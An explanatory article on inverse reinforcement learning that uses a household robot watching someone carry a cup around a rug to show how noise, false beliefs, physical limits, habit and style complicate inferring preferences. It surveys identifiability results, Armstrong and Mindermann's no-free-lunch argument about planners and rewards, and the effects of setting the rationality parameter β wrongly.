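# Inverse reinforcement learning from imperfect and unusual human demonstrations

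## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and what it assumes about people

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone wants from what they do. These methods take a record of behaviour, such as a driver's routes or a person's movements around a kitchen, and produce a reward function, which gives each situation and action a number for how much the person values it. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high reward.

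Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people want from how they behave, so it requires an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. IRL methods usually assume that people act nearly optimally to get what they want, which is often false. People make mistakes, act on outdated information and have physical limits. Some also do a task in an unusual way because they prefer it. An observer who treats all unusual behaviour as mistaken will miss real preferences, but treating it all as preferred would include mistakes in the inferred goal.

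### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

IRL researchers, like those in reinforcement learning, describe a task as a Markov decision process. A state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is something the person can do there. The transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on anything that happened before $s$. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward function $R(s,a)$ gives the number that the person attaches to taking $a$ in $s$. For someone carrying tea across a kitchen, the state is where they stand and how full the cup is, an action is a step in some direction, and the transition function includes the chance of a spill. The reward function might subtract a little for every step and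 a lot for a spill.

The value of a policy is the total reward to expect from following it:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Here $t$ counts time steps, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that could happen under the policy, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state.

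Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated everything except $R$ as known and asked which reward functions could lie behind "observed, optimal behavior". They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill from an expert, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out their main result for a finite number of states. Write $a_1$ for whichever action the policy picks in a state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

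$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\succeq 0$$

$R$ is now a list with one reward per state, $P_a$ is the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\succeq 0$ means that no entry is negative. The expression $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the value of each state for someone who follows the policy. So the condition requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those that any other action leads to.

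A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many less trivial rewards, so even perfect demonstrations don't determine the reward function. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and among those they preferred small rewards. Their problem statement assumed optimal behaviour, but according to The Gradient, they listed suboptimal behaviour among the important problems left to solve.

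### Why infer a reward at all

Roboticists also use a simpler method, behaviour cloning, which skips the reward function and copies the expert's actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, explain its drawback with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert drive. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, and fails at junctions the expert never visited. Small errors make this worse, because each one takes the robot further from the states it saw in training. A robot that has learned that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route anywhere. The reward can also still work for a machine with different joints or wheels, while the expert's actions may not suit it.

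There is also a practical reason. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that for a task like driving it may be hard to write down how the things a driver cares about trade off against each other. Watching drivers is easier. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, at Google Maps. Engineers there fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

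How accurate the inferred reward has to be depends on what it is for. Apprenticeship learning seeks a policy whose features (measurable quantities such as distance or time on fast roads) add up, on average, to nearly the same totals as the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, with the weights bounded in size, this policy does almost as well as the expert under the true reward, even if the true weights are never recovered. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) similarly distinguish imitation, for which a wrong reward is good enough if it produces good behaviour, from understanding what a person wants, for which it is not. The second purpose is much harder to achieve, and it is the one that matters when a demonstrator errs or has unusual tastes.

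### From a reward to a choice

An optimal demonstrator never picks an action that is worse than another. Under that assumption a single slip is enough to rule out the true reward function, so most IRL methods allow for some randomness. The common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}$$

$P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the demonstrator picks action $a$ in state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards. The exponential function, $\exp$, turns equal differences in value into equal ratios of probability. Dividing by the sum over all available actions $a'$ makes the probabilities add up to one. When the inverse temperature β is 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best action approaches one, so the demonstrator's behavior approaches optimality.

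Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. It is just as standard in work that learns from people's comparisons instead of their actions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that researchers in that area usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback. That single number then has to account for everything a person does that the reward function doesn't explain.

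Researchers interpret the randomness in the Boltzmann rule in more than one way. In the econometric tradition that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best option, but each action carries a private bonus or penalty that the observer can't see. If these follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve) with scale σ, the observer sees exactly a Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead interprets the same formula as an inability to optimise the true reward. Both interpretations can fit the same choices equally well, but under the first the person has made no mistakes. The difficulty of telling noise from deliberate style therefore begins with the standard formula itself.

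IRL also needs a probability for a whole trajectory, meaning a full sequence of states and actions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the one that most later work builds on:

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp(\theta^{\top}f_{\zeta})}{Z(\theta)}$$

ζ is the trajectory. $f_\zeta$ is a list of feature counts along it, for example the number of steps and the number of those that land on a rug. θ is a list of weights, one per feature, so $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results and gives the trajectory's total reward. $Z(\theta)$ is the sum of $\exp(\theta^\top f_\zeta)$ over all possible trajectories. Where chance affects what happens next, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities as well, as an approximation. There is no β because the size of θ does its job: doubling every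 weight makes the demonstrator look twice as consistent.

Many distributions over trajectories match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is named for choosing the one with the most entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond that match. To fit the weights θ, an algorithm compares the demonstrated counts with the predicted counts and adjusts the weights until the two agree.

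The trajectory formula and the action-by-action rule can assign different probabilities to the same path. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The trajectory formula gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action rule splits the probability in half at the first fork, so the unshared path gets 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each, even though the traveller's preferences are the same in both cases.

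They tested both on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On unseen trips, the trajectory formula's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3 per cent for the action rule and 72.4 per cent for a model that predicts the fastest route. The gains are modest, and I give as much weight to how the team prepared the data. Before training, they discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy, which would have excluded trips where a driver had a good reason to go in circles.

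Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are the two standard demonstrator models. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) adds a third common one, causal entropy maximisation. This model is closely related to the Boltzmann rule, but the demonstrator also earns a bonus for keeping choices random. Skalse and Abate judge real human behaviour to be much more complex than any of these models.

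### A cup, a rug and two routes

Suppose a person carries a full cup from the kitchen counter to the table while a household robot watches. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses a rug, while the long route takes 7 steps and avoids it. The person takes the long route 8 times in 10. Most other people in the house walk across the rug.

Optimality can explain a mixture like this only if the two routes are worth exactly the same. The Boltzmann rule does better. Write $V_L$ and $V_S$ for the values of the long and short routes and divide one probability by the other, so that the sum in the denominator cancels:

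$$\frac{P(\text{long})}{P(\text{short})}=\exp\big(\beta(V_L-V_S)\big)=\frac{0.8}{0.2}=4,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta(V_L-V_S)=\ln 4\approx 1.39$$

The rule extracts only this one number from the ten trips, which is not enough to determine both β and how much the person dislikes the rug. If each step has a reward of −1 and crossing the rug has a reward of $-w$, then $V_L-V_S=w-3$. At β = 5, crossing the rug is as bad for the person as about 3.3 steps, while at β = 0.5 it is as bad as about 5.8. A consistent person with a mild dislike of the rug and an erratic person with a strong one can therefore produce the same record of trips. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for players in competitive games, where multiplying the rewards and the temperature (1/β) by the same factor does not change the predicted behaviour.

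More trips would make the 1.39 more precise, since ten trips give only a rough estimate, but they would never separate its two factors. Different trips would help a little. If the robot also saw the person choose when the detour took 5 extra steps instead of 3, the two frequencies together would show how many extra steps the person would take to avoid the rug. Transport researchers estimate the value of time from route choices in much the same way. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) explains that they have to fix the scale first and that nothing they left out may vary along with time and cost. The same review warns that when the description of the state omits something relevant, the learned reward can also include the effects of the person's beliefs and constraints.

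In the kitchen there is plenty to omit. At least five explanations fit the trips.

The person may not want to walk on the rug, perhaps to keep it clean. If so, a helpful robot should also go around the rug and leave it in place.

The choice may also have been random. Someone who tosses a coin before each trip will take the long way on at least eight of ten trips about 5 per cent of the time. If the choice was random, the trips are no evidence of how the person feels about the rug, and a robot fetching the cup should take the short route and save three steps.

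If the person wrongly believes that the rug is wet, the robot should tell them it is dry and then cross it. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe a similar case in which someone walks to a café that has already closed. An IRL method that assumes people have full knowledge would infer that the person wanted a walk.

Perhaps the person uses a walking frame, with a tray for the cup, and the frame catches on the rug. The short route is then barely in the choice set, the set of things the person could have done. Steinhardt and Evans also warn that an observer who assumes people can take actions they cannot may conclude that they strongly value not taking them. The robot should carry the cup across the rug itself and offer to take the rug away. If it mistakes the frame's effect for a dislike of crossing the rug, it will go around the rug and leave it in place.

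The last possible explanation is habit. Maybe a cabinet used to block the short route, and the person still takes the old path. The robot can cross the rug and mention that the way is clear, but it shouldn't push the person to change, since some people are fond of their routines.

### Non-ideal is not the same as atypical

A demonstration is non-ideal if it falls short by the demonstrator's own reward function, and atypical if it differs from what most people do. The walking-frame user's long route is atypical, but it is a good choice for someone with a frame. Forgetting a password is typical but non-ideal, since people don't want to do it. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting and resetting passwords, from which an IRL method might infer that the person's aim was to reset them. A robot that treated majority behaviour as correct would send the frame user over the rug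 and fail to recognise the forgotten passwords as mistakes.

In the kitchen all five explanations make the long route atypical. They disagree about which trips, if any, were mistakes:

| Explanation | What it is | Trips that fall short by the person's own reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the rug | Style | The 2 short ones, unless the person had a reason to hurry |
| Random choice | Noise | The 8 long ones |
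| False belief that the rug is wet | Systematic error | The 8 long ones, judged by the facts and not by the belief |
| Walking frame | Physical limit | None of the long ones |
| Habit | Systematic error, or style if the person would stand by it | The 8 long ones, or none of them |

The lapses are the two trips across the rug if the person dislikes it, but the other eight if the person was choosing at random. So a robot can't remove the errors from its data before inferring the reward, because it needs some idea of the reward to identify them.

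Noise has no stable pattern across repetitions, so enough trips would show that the person was tossing a coin. The other four explanations can all lead someone to take the long route consistently, so counting trips won't separate them. They differ in what would make the person switch routes. A systematic error should go away once the person notices it and can correct it, and a physical limit stops mattering when the body or the room changes, but a style would persist through both.

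## Why behaviour alone does not reveal intent

Even if the person with the cup never made a mistake, and the robot had watched thousands of trips instead of ten, the robot couldn't tell how much the person minds crossing the rug. A perfect demonstrator takes the long route every time if crossing the rug is worse than walking the 3 extra steps, so the trips look the same whether crossing it is as bad as 4 extra steps or 400.

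The robot can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching the person in other rooms. But if the person might also be making mistakes, there is a worse kind of ambiguity that no amount of watching can remove.

### What a perfect demonstrator leaves open

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, never changes what an optimal person does in any environment. They call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability and remove it by convention, rescaling every reward function so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1.

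They call the rest experimental unidentifiability, which arises when the environment contains no choice that would distinguish two reward functions. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and some of its paths run through square y. The agent may care only about x, or it may like y a little as well. Observing it in a maze with different walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, y must be worth something to it.

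A demonstrator whose choices are partly random reveals more, because the frequencies show how strongly they prefer one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much more for entropy-regularised choice, the model with a bonus for randomness. Every reward function that produces the policy $\pi$ in a given environment has the form

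$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here λ is the weight on randomness, corresponding to 1/β, and $v$ can be any function that assigns each state a number. Every choice of $v$ gives a reward function that reproduces the behaviour perfectly. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the observer needs to infer $nk$ rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers and leaves $n$ undetermined.

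Behaviour does not determine a unique reward function, because a choice shows only the total of an action's immediate reward and what it leads to later. For example, we can take any reward function that fits a person's trips across a kitchen, add $5\gamma$ for every step into the doorway, and subtract 5 for every step out of it. The subtraction comes one time step later, so discounting shrinks it to $5\gamma$ and the two cancel. The new reward function predicts the same behaviour, but it seems to describe someone who loves arriving in doorways. Researchers call this change potential shaping. It does no harm while the kitchen stays the same, but if remodelling makes the same step lead into a cupboard, a robot that attached the added reward to the step will predict that the person walks into the cupboard.

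Rawat and Rust count this ambiguity among the foundational problems that econometrics and IRL share. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues, and stresses that it holds no matter how rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite sets of states and actions. In that broader setting, the observer also learns nothing about the reward for events that have zero probability under the person's policy.

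### Watching the same person in different places

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can decide where every action leads. To find the state the person likes best, the experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to its partner. Each round halves the number of candidates, and a similar process finds the worst state. For every other state, the person then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. When the person has no preference between the two, the state's value is 1 − α. The experimenter finds this α by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in, and can test all the states at once. The number of environments needed for $d$ states and an accuracy of ε therefore grows only as fast as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$.

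Nobody can rebuild a kitchen that freely, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the learner could only place walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Their best attempt with a single maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They then had an algorithm choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, this method's largest error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The simulated agent always acted optimally, so these figures measure only the ambiguity that comes from the surroundings.

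More data does not make up for collecting it in the wrong environment. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that share the same features but have different layouts. A reward function learned in the first grid works in both. One learned in the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback, because too many reward functions fit the feedback from the second grid.

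Under entropy-regularised choice, two environments can be enough. Each leaves its own function $v$ undetermined, but the formula has to give the same reward function in both. This gives one equation for each state-action pair, with only $2n$ unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the reward function is determined up to an added constant. Two demonstrators in the same environment can also suffice if they share a reward function but have different discount factors γ, so that one is more patient than the other. The theorem assumes that λ is known, which it isn't for the robot in the kitchen.

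Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned "differ enough" into a test that a computer can run. Write $P^i_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$ in expert $i$'s environment. Two experts determine the reward function up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2n-1$$

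The rank is the number of independent equations. It was the required 35 in all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states. More experts add more blocks to the matrix.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts will determine the reward function if the state includes something that changes by itself and that nobody can influence, such as the weather. For example, a person's actions in a kitchen cannot show whether they love sunshine. Often the reward function doesn't need to be fully determined. In a 400-state grid with a random wind, experts under four different wind patterns gave enough information to train an optimal policy for new patterns, although the reward function remained undetermined. Restricting the reward function to a few known features can also help. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the team could not recover the unrestricted reward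 function, but they recovered it exactly when they restricted it to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment.

Other researchers use a convention to choose among the reward functions that explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the assumption that the reward function is sparse or has low rank, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets a particular least-squares solution. A convention gives a unique answer, but that answer is the person's own reward function only if the person fits the convention.

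All these remedies require the observer to know a model of the demonstrator already, and Rolland and colleagues concede that real people don't follow their model. Changing how the person discounts the future can be enough to stop an observer from working out what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone for whom joining a gym has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$ and the benefits of exercise have a reward of $30$. This person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward $t$ steps away by $1+t$. At the start, joining and exercising is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so they join. One step later, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so they go home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that for people who discount in such ways, behaviour generally can't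 identify even the correct optimal policy, however much of it the observer sees and even if the observer knows the discounting rule.

### Splitting a person into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about the demonstrator model, which they call a planner. The planner is a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. They assume the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of the policy $\pi$, which covers what the person would do in every state, so watching for longer would teach the observer nothing. The observer must still split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$.

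Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Suppose, for simplicity, that the person in the kitchen takes the long route every time. An observer could decide that the person wants above all to spill tea on the rug. That explanation fits the trips perfectly if the planner returns the long route whatever the person wants.

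Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs that fit any given policy. They use a reward function $R_\pi$, which gives 1 for the action the person takes in each state and 0 for every other action, and a greedy planner $p_g$, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. A minus sign before a planner means that it receives the negative of the reward function, so $-p(R)=p(-R)$.

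| Planner and reward function | Why the person takes the long route | What a robot serving that reward function would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward: $(p_\pi,\,0)$ | They want nothing and go that way regardless | Anything |
| Greedy planner, reward for each action taken: $(p_g,\,R_\pi)$ | They want to make exactly the moves they make | Copy the person, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy planner, the negative of that reward: $(-p_g,\,-R_\pi)$ | They hate every move they make and always pick the worst | Anything but what the person does |

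None of these pairs involves the rug, yet each predicts every trip as well as the true explanation would. Negating both parts of a sensible pair also leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. If $(p,R)$ describes someone who dislikes walking on the rug and plans well, then $(-p,-R)$ describes someone who likes walking on it and plans as badly as possible.

To measure the possible damage, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, the reward that a robot's policy $\rho$ loses compared with the best policy for the person's true reward function. They take over a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals:

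$$\max_{R}\operatorname{Reg}(\rho,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\rho',R}\operatorname{Reg}(\rho',R)$$

Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. This is because, for any reward function $R$, the robot loses under $-R$ whatever it gains under $R$. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one regret must be half of that gap or more.

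In the kitchen, suppose the right route is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A robot that always takes the long route risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its average regret is 1, whichever route is right. So if every reward function remains possible, even a robot that knows the person's behaviour perfectly can't guarantee a better result than the coin. This bound covers only the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the person probably likes walking on the rug in secret. But an observer who thinks that unlikely needs some reason other than the trips they have seen.

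### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a habit known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this preference would let an observer infer intent from behaviour. They measure the complexity of each pair of planner and reward function by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it.

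One short instruction turns the simplest pair that fits the behaviour into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs in the table. For the greedy pair, those lines only have to check whether an action matches the policy and search for the largest reward. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes little code, so a sensible pair and its opposite have nearly the same length.

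These two results are proved for programming languages that can express the few operations involved briefly, adding no more than some small number $c$ to the length of a program. Complexity depends on the language, so the results would fail in a language designed so that the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair and every other pair takes pages to write. Ordinary languages seem to meet the condition, but defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem, so Armstrong and Mindermann call their general claims about human behaviour semi-formal.

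The last step, that a sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, is an unproven conjecture, and there are three arguments for it. First, a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to give the size of that effect for chocolate and for wine. Second, what counts as a mistake varies. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles are rational. Third, thousands of years of thought about rationality have produced no simple rule for telling wants from errors.

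This argument has a gap, because human behaviour is so complex that a complex pair of planner and reward function could still be the shortest way to generate it. If brains do contain something like goals and a faulty planner, the shortest program for the policy might include them, and the sensible pair would then be as simple as any other.

The reply in the same paper is that a sensible pair generates behaviour and also determines how far the person falls short in each state. For the degenerate pairs, the shortfall is trivial, either zero everywhere or the same at every step. Unless a short program can work out the real shortfalls from behaviour alone, the sensible pair must contain this extra information. Nobody has found such a program, which is evidence for the conjecture but doesn't prove it.

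The sign problem doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if a sensible pair turned out to be the simplest of all, its opposite would be almost as simple, and the two reward functions favour opposite actions. Physicists can also put two cancelling minus signs into a theory, and nobody thinks this discredits Occam's razor. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, explains why the robot's case is different. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but it doesn't matter which one is used for prediction. A robot, however, discards the planner and acts on the reward function, so the minus sign determines whether it crosses the rug.

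Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length, the indifferent pair is still as simple as before, and so are the other two under one further assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would still allow combinations of them, such as a person who is indifferent in half of the states and greedy in the rest.

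### What the observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, which can't be learned from observation. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely or about what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that we can't conclude what ought to be from facts about what is alone.

Boltzmann rationality is already a normative assumption because it presumes that people choose better options more often, so the theorems about several environments don't contradict the ones about planners. Cao and colleagues and Rolland and colleagues fix the planner and solve for the reward function, while Armstrong and Mindermann leave both open. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that any inferred reward depends partly on the observer's assumptions, not that IRL is impossible.

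The assumptions that must be added to behaviour to infer intent may be small. *normative assumptions need not be complex*, another follow-up post, argues that a simple assumption can single out a very complicated reward function. For example, "what the person would choose if they knew the facts" takes one line to write, however complicated the resulting reward function is. Banning bad pairs of planner and reward function one at a time is less promising, because it is easy to build new ones from the old.

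People often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes. The theorems apply to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A robot could learn these assumptions by asking people which actions were mistakes. This is risky for unusual people such as the person with the walking frame, because the rest of the household might call that person's longer route silly. Asking that person directly is better, but it assumes that people report their wants honestly and accurately. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

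*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) defends a more specific assumption, instrumental rationality, meaning that people value the means to their ends. If Miriam gets a flu shot, an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. The same reasoning lets a machine work out many values from a few, which would greatly reduce how much it has to observe. But these links between values don't show which outcome she wants, because someone who wanted the flu would just as consistently want to avoid the vaccine. The observer rules this out by inferring Miriam's first value from her action, and that inference fails when a person acts on a false belief, such as wrongly thinking that the rug is wet.

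Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in poker with a strong hand. She may want to win money, or she may be attracted to her opponent, Bob, and judge from his confident play that he will win and be flattered. Observing how she decides could reveal her motive, since she would calculate the odds from the cards in the first case and read Bob's behaviour in the second. The observer would still have to know what each part of her decision procedure represents, which is much harder with a brain than with labelled computer code.

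### How much a practical method needs

In his post *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano poses the problem without its practical obstacles. He imagines a computer with unlimited power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks how it could find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open. Better prediction won't solve it, because a perfect model of a person leads only to perfect imitation. To do better than the person, a machine needs an error model, which identifies the parts of the behaviour to discard as mistakes. Christiano calls this model "the main affair" and doubts that it will be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

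Many applications, such as imitation, don't require the true reward function, and even a machine that moves to a new environment may need only part of it, as the grid with the wind showed. Armstrong and Mindermann also think there are many options between assuming Boltzmann rationality and assuming only simplicity. They point to work that starts with a nearly Boltzmann planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. They want weak assumptions because a wrong model of what people want can make a machine confidently do the wrong thing.

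Christiano accepts that IRL works in narrow domains such as driving, where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is approximately right. He does not extend this to tasks such as designing a city. For most of the household, carrying a cup across the kitchen is probably similar to driving, and the robot doesn't need to know the exact penalty for crossing the rug or prove that nobody is anti-greedy. But an error model that suits everyone else can still lead the robot to the wrong conclusion about the one person who takes the long way round.

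## Treating deviations as random noise or low skill

The most common error model has a single parameter, the inverse temperature β in the Boltzmann rule. The observer assumes one reward function and lowers β until the rule allows for as many poor choices as the person makes. This works reasonably well for people who make random mistakes, but it can fail completely for the person who avoids the rug.

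### Letting β absorb the deviations

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for this approach. Suppose the observer knows only how far a person's average reward falls short of the best possible. Of all the patterns of choice with that shortfall, the Boltzmann rule has the most entropy. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β, whatever kinds of mistakes caused it.

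Earlier work usually set β to 1 or another convenient constant rather than measuring it, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) note in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They gave the demonstrator a known reward function to pursue and chose the β that made the resulting behaviour most probable. In the kitchen, the robot could ask the person to take the shortest route, then estimate β from their slips. With β known, it could use the ten trips with the cup to infer how much the person dislikes the rug. This works only if the person is equally careful in both tasks, and is willing and able to adopt someone else's goal.

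Setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a person makes a choice that is worse than the best one by Δ, according to their own reward function. If the observer's estimate of β is $\hat\beta$, then under the true reward function

$$P(\text{that choice})\le e^{-\hat\beta\Delta}$$

For a mistake that adds 3 steps, this limit is 5 per cent at $\hat\beta=1$ and about 3 in 10 million at $\hat\beta=5$. At the higher estimate, one slip is enough to make the observer abandon the true reward function for another under which the slip was a good move. A low estimate makes the observer learn more slowly, and at zero the observer learns nothing. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same asymmetry in gridworld tests, where learning from few demonstrations went best when the assumed β was below the true one.

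Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, who steered through a grid with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β to each person gave better reward estimates from these demonstrations than assuming β = 1. When the same people compared pairs of routes, which they did almost perfectly, fitting β made little difference.

Fitting β can also partly compensate for systematic errors. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, it helped when demonstrators gave too little weight to the future, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even a close fit to the behaviour did not always identify the reward. For extremely short-sighted demonstrators, the Boltzmann rule reproduced the behaviour almost exactly, but about equally well with many different reward functions.

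### How a preference becomes randomness

All of this assumes that the true reward function is among those the observer considers. Suppose the robot's model of the kitchen includes only the length of a route, at a reward of −1 per step. The long route, with its 3 extra steps, is then worth 3 less than the short one. The person still takes it 8 times in 10, which requires

$$\beta\,(V_L-V_S)=-3\beta=\ln 4\approx 1.39,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\approx-0.46$$

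The standard model doesn't allow a negative β, which would describe someone who prefers worse routes. Of the values it allows, β = 0 fits best, because any positive β makes the long route less likely than the short one. At β = 1, for example, the long route's probability is under 5 per cent. The robot therefore infers that the person chooses at random.

More data would not help. If the person took the long route on all of a thousand trips, the best non-negative fit would still be β = 0, the same as for someone who chose by tossing a coin. The model cannot represent a preference for the long route, so it treats a perfectly consistent choice as random.

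If we now add a feature for crossing the rug, with a reward of $-w$, and fix β at 1, the long route is worth $w-3$ more than the short one. The model then predicts the observed 80 per cent exactly when $w=3+1.39=4.39$. The person now appears to have a definite dislike of crossing the rug, but the robot would infer the same 4.39 if the person used a walking frame or wrongly believed that the rug was wet.

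Researchers have produced the same failure with a real robot arm. For *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), 12 people each pushed a robot arm as it carried a cup, to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then calculated what β the robot would have inferred if it had known about only some of these features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) later reported that corrections to a feature the robot knew about gave a high β, while corrections to an unknown feature gave a low β for every feature it did know, so these deliberate corrections looked erratic.

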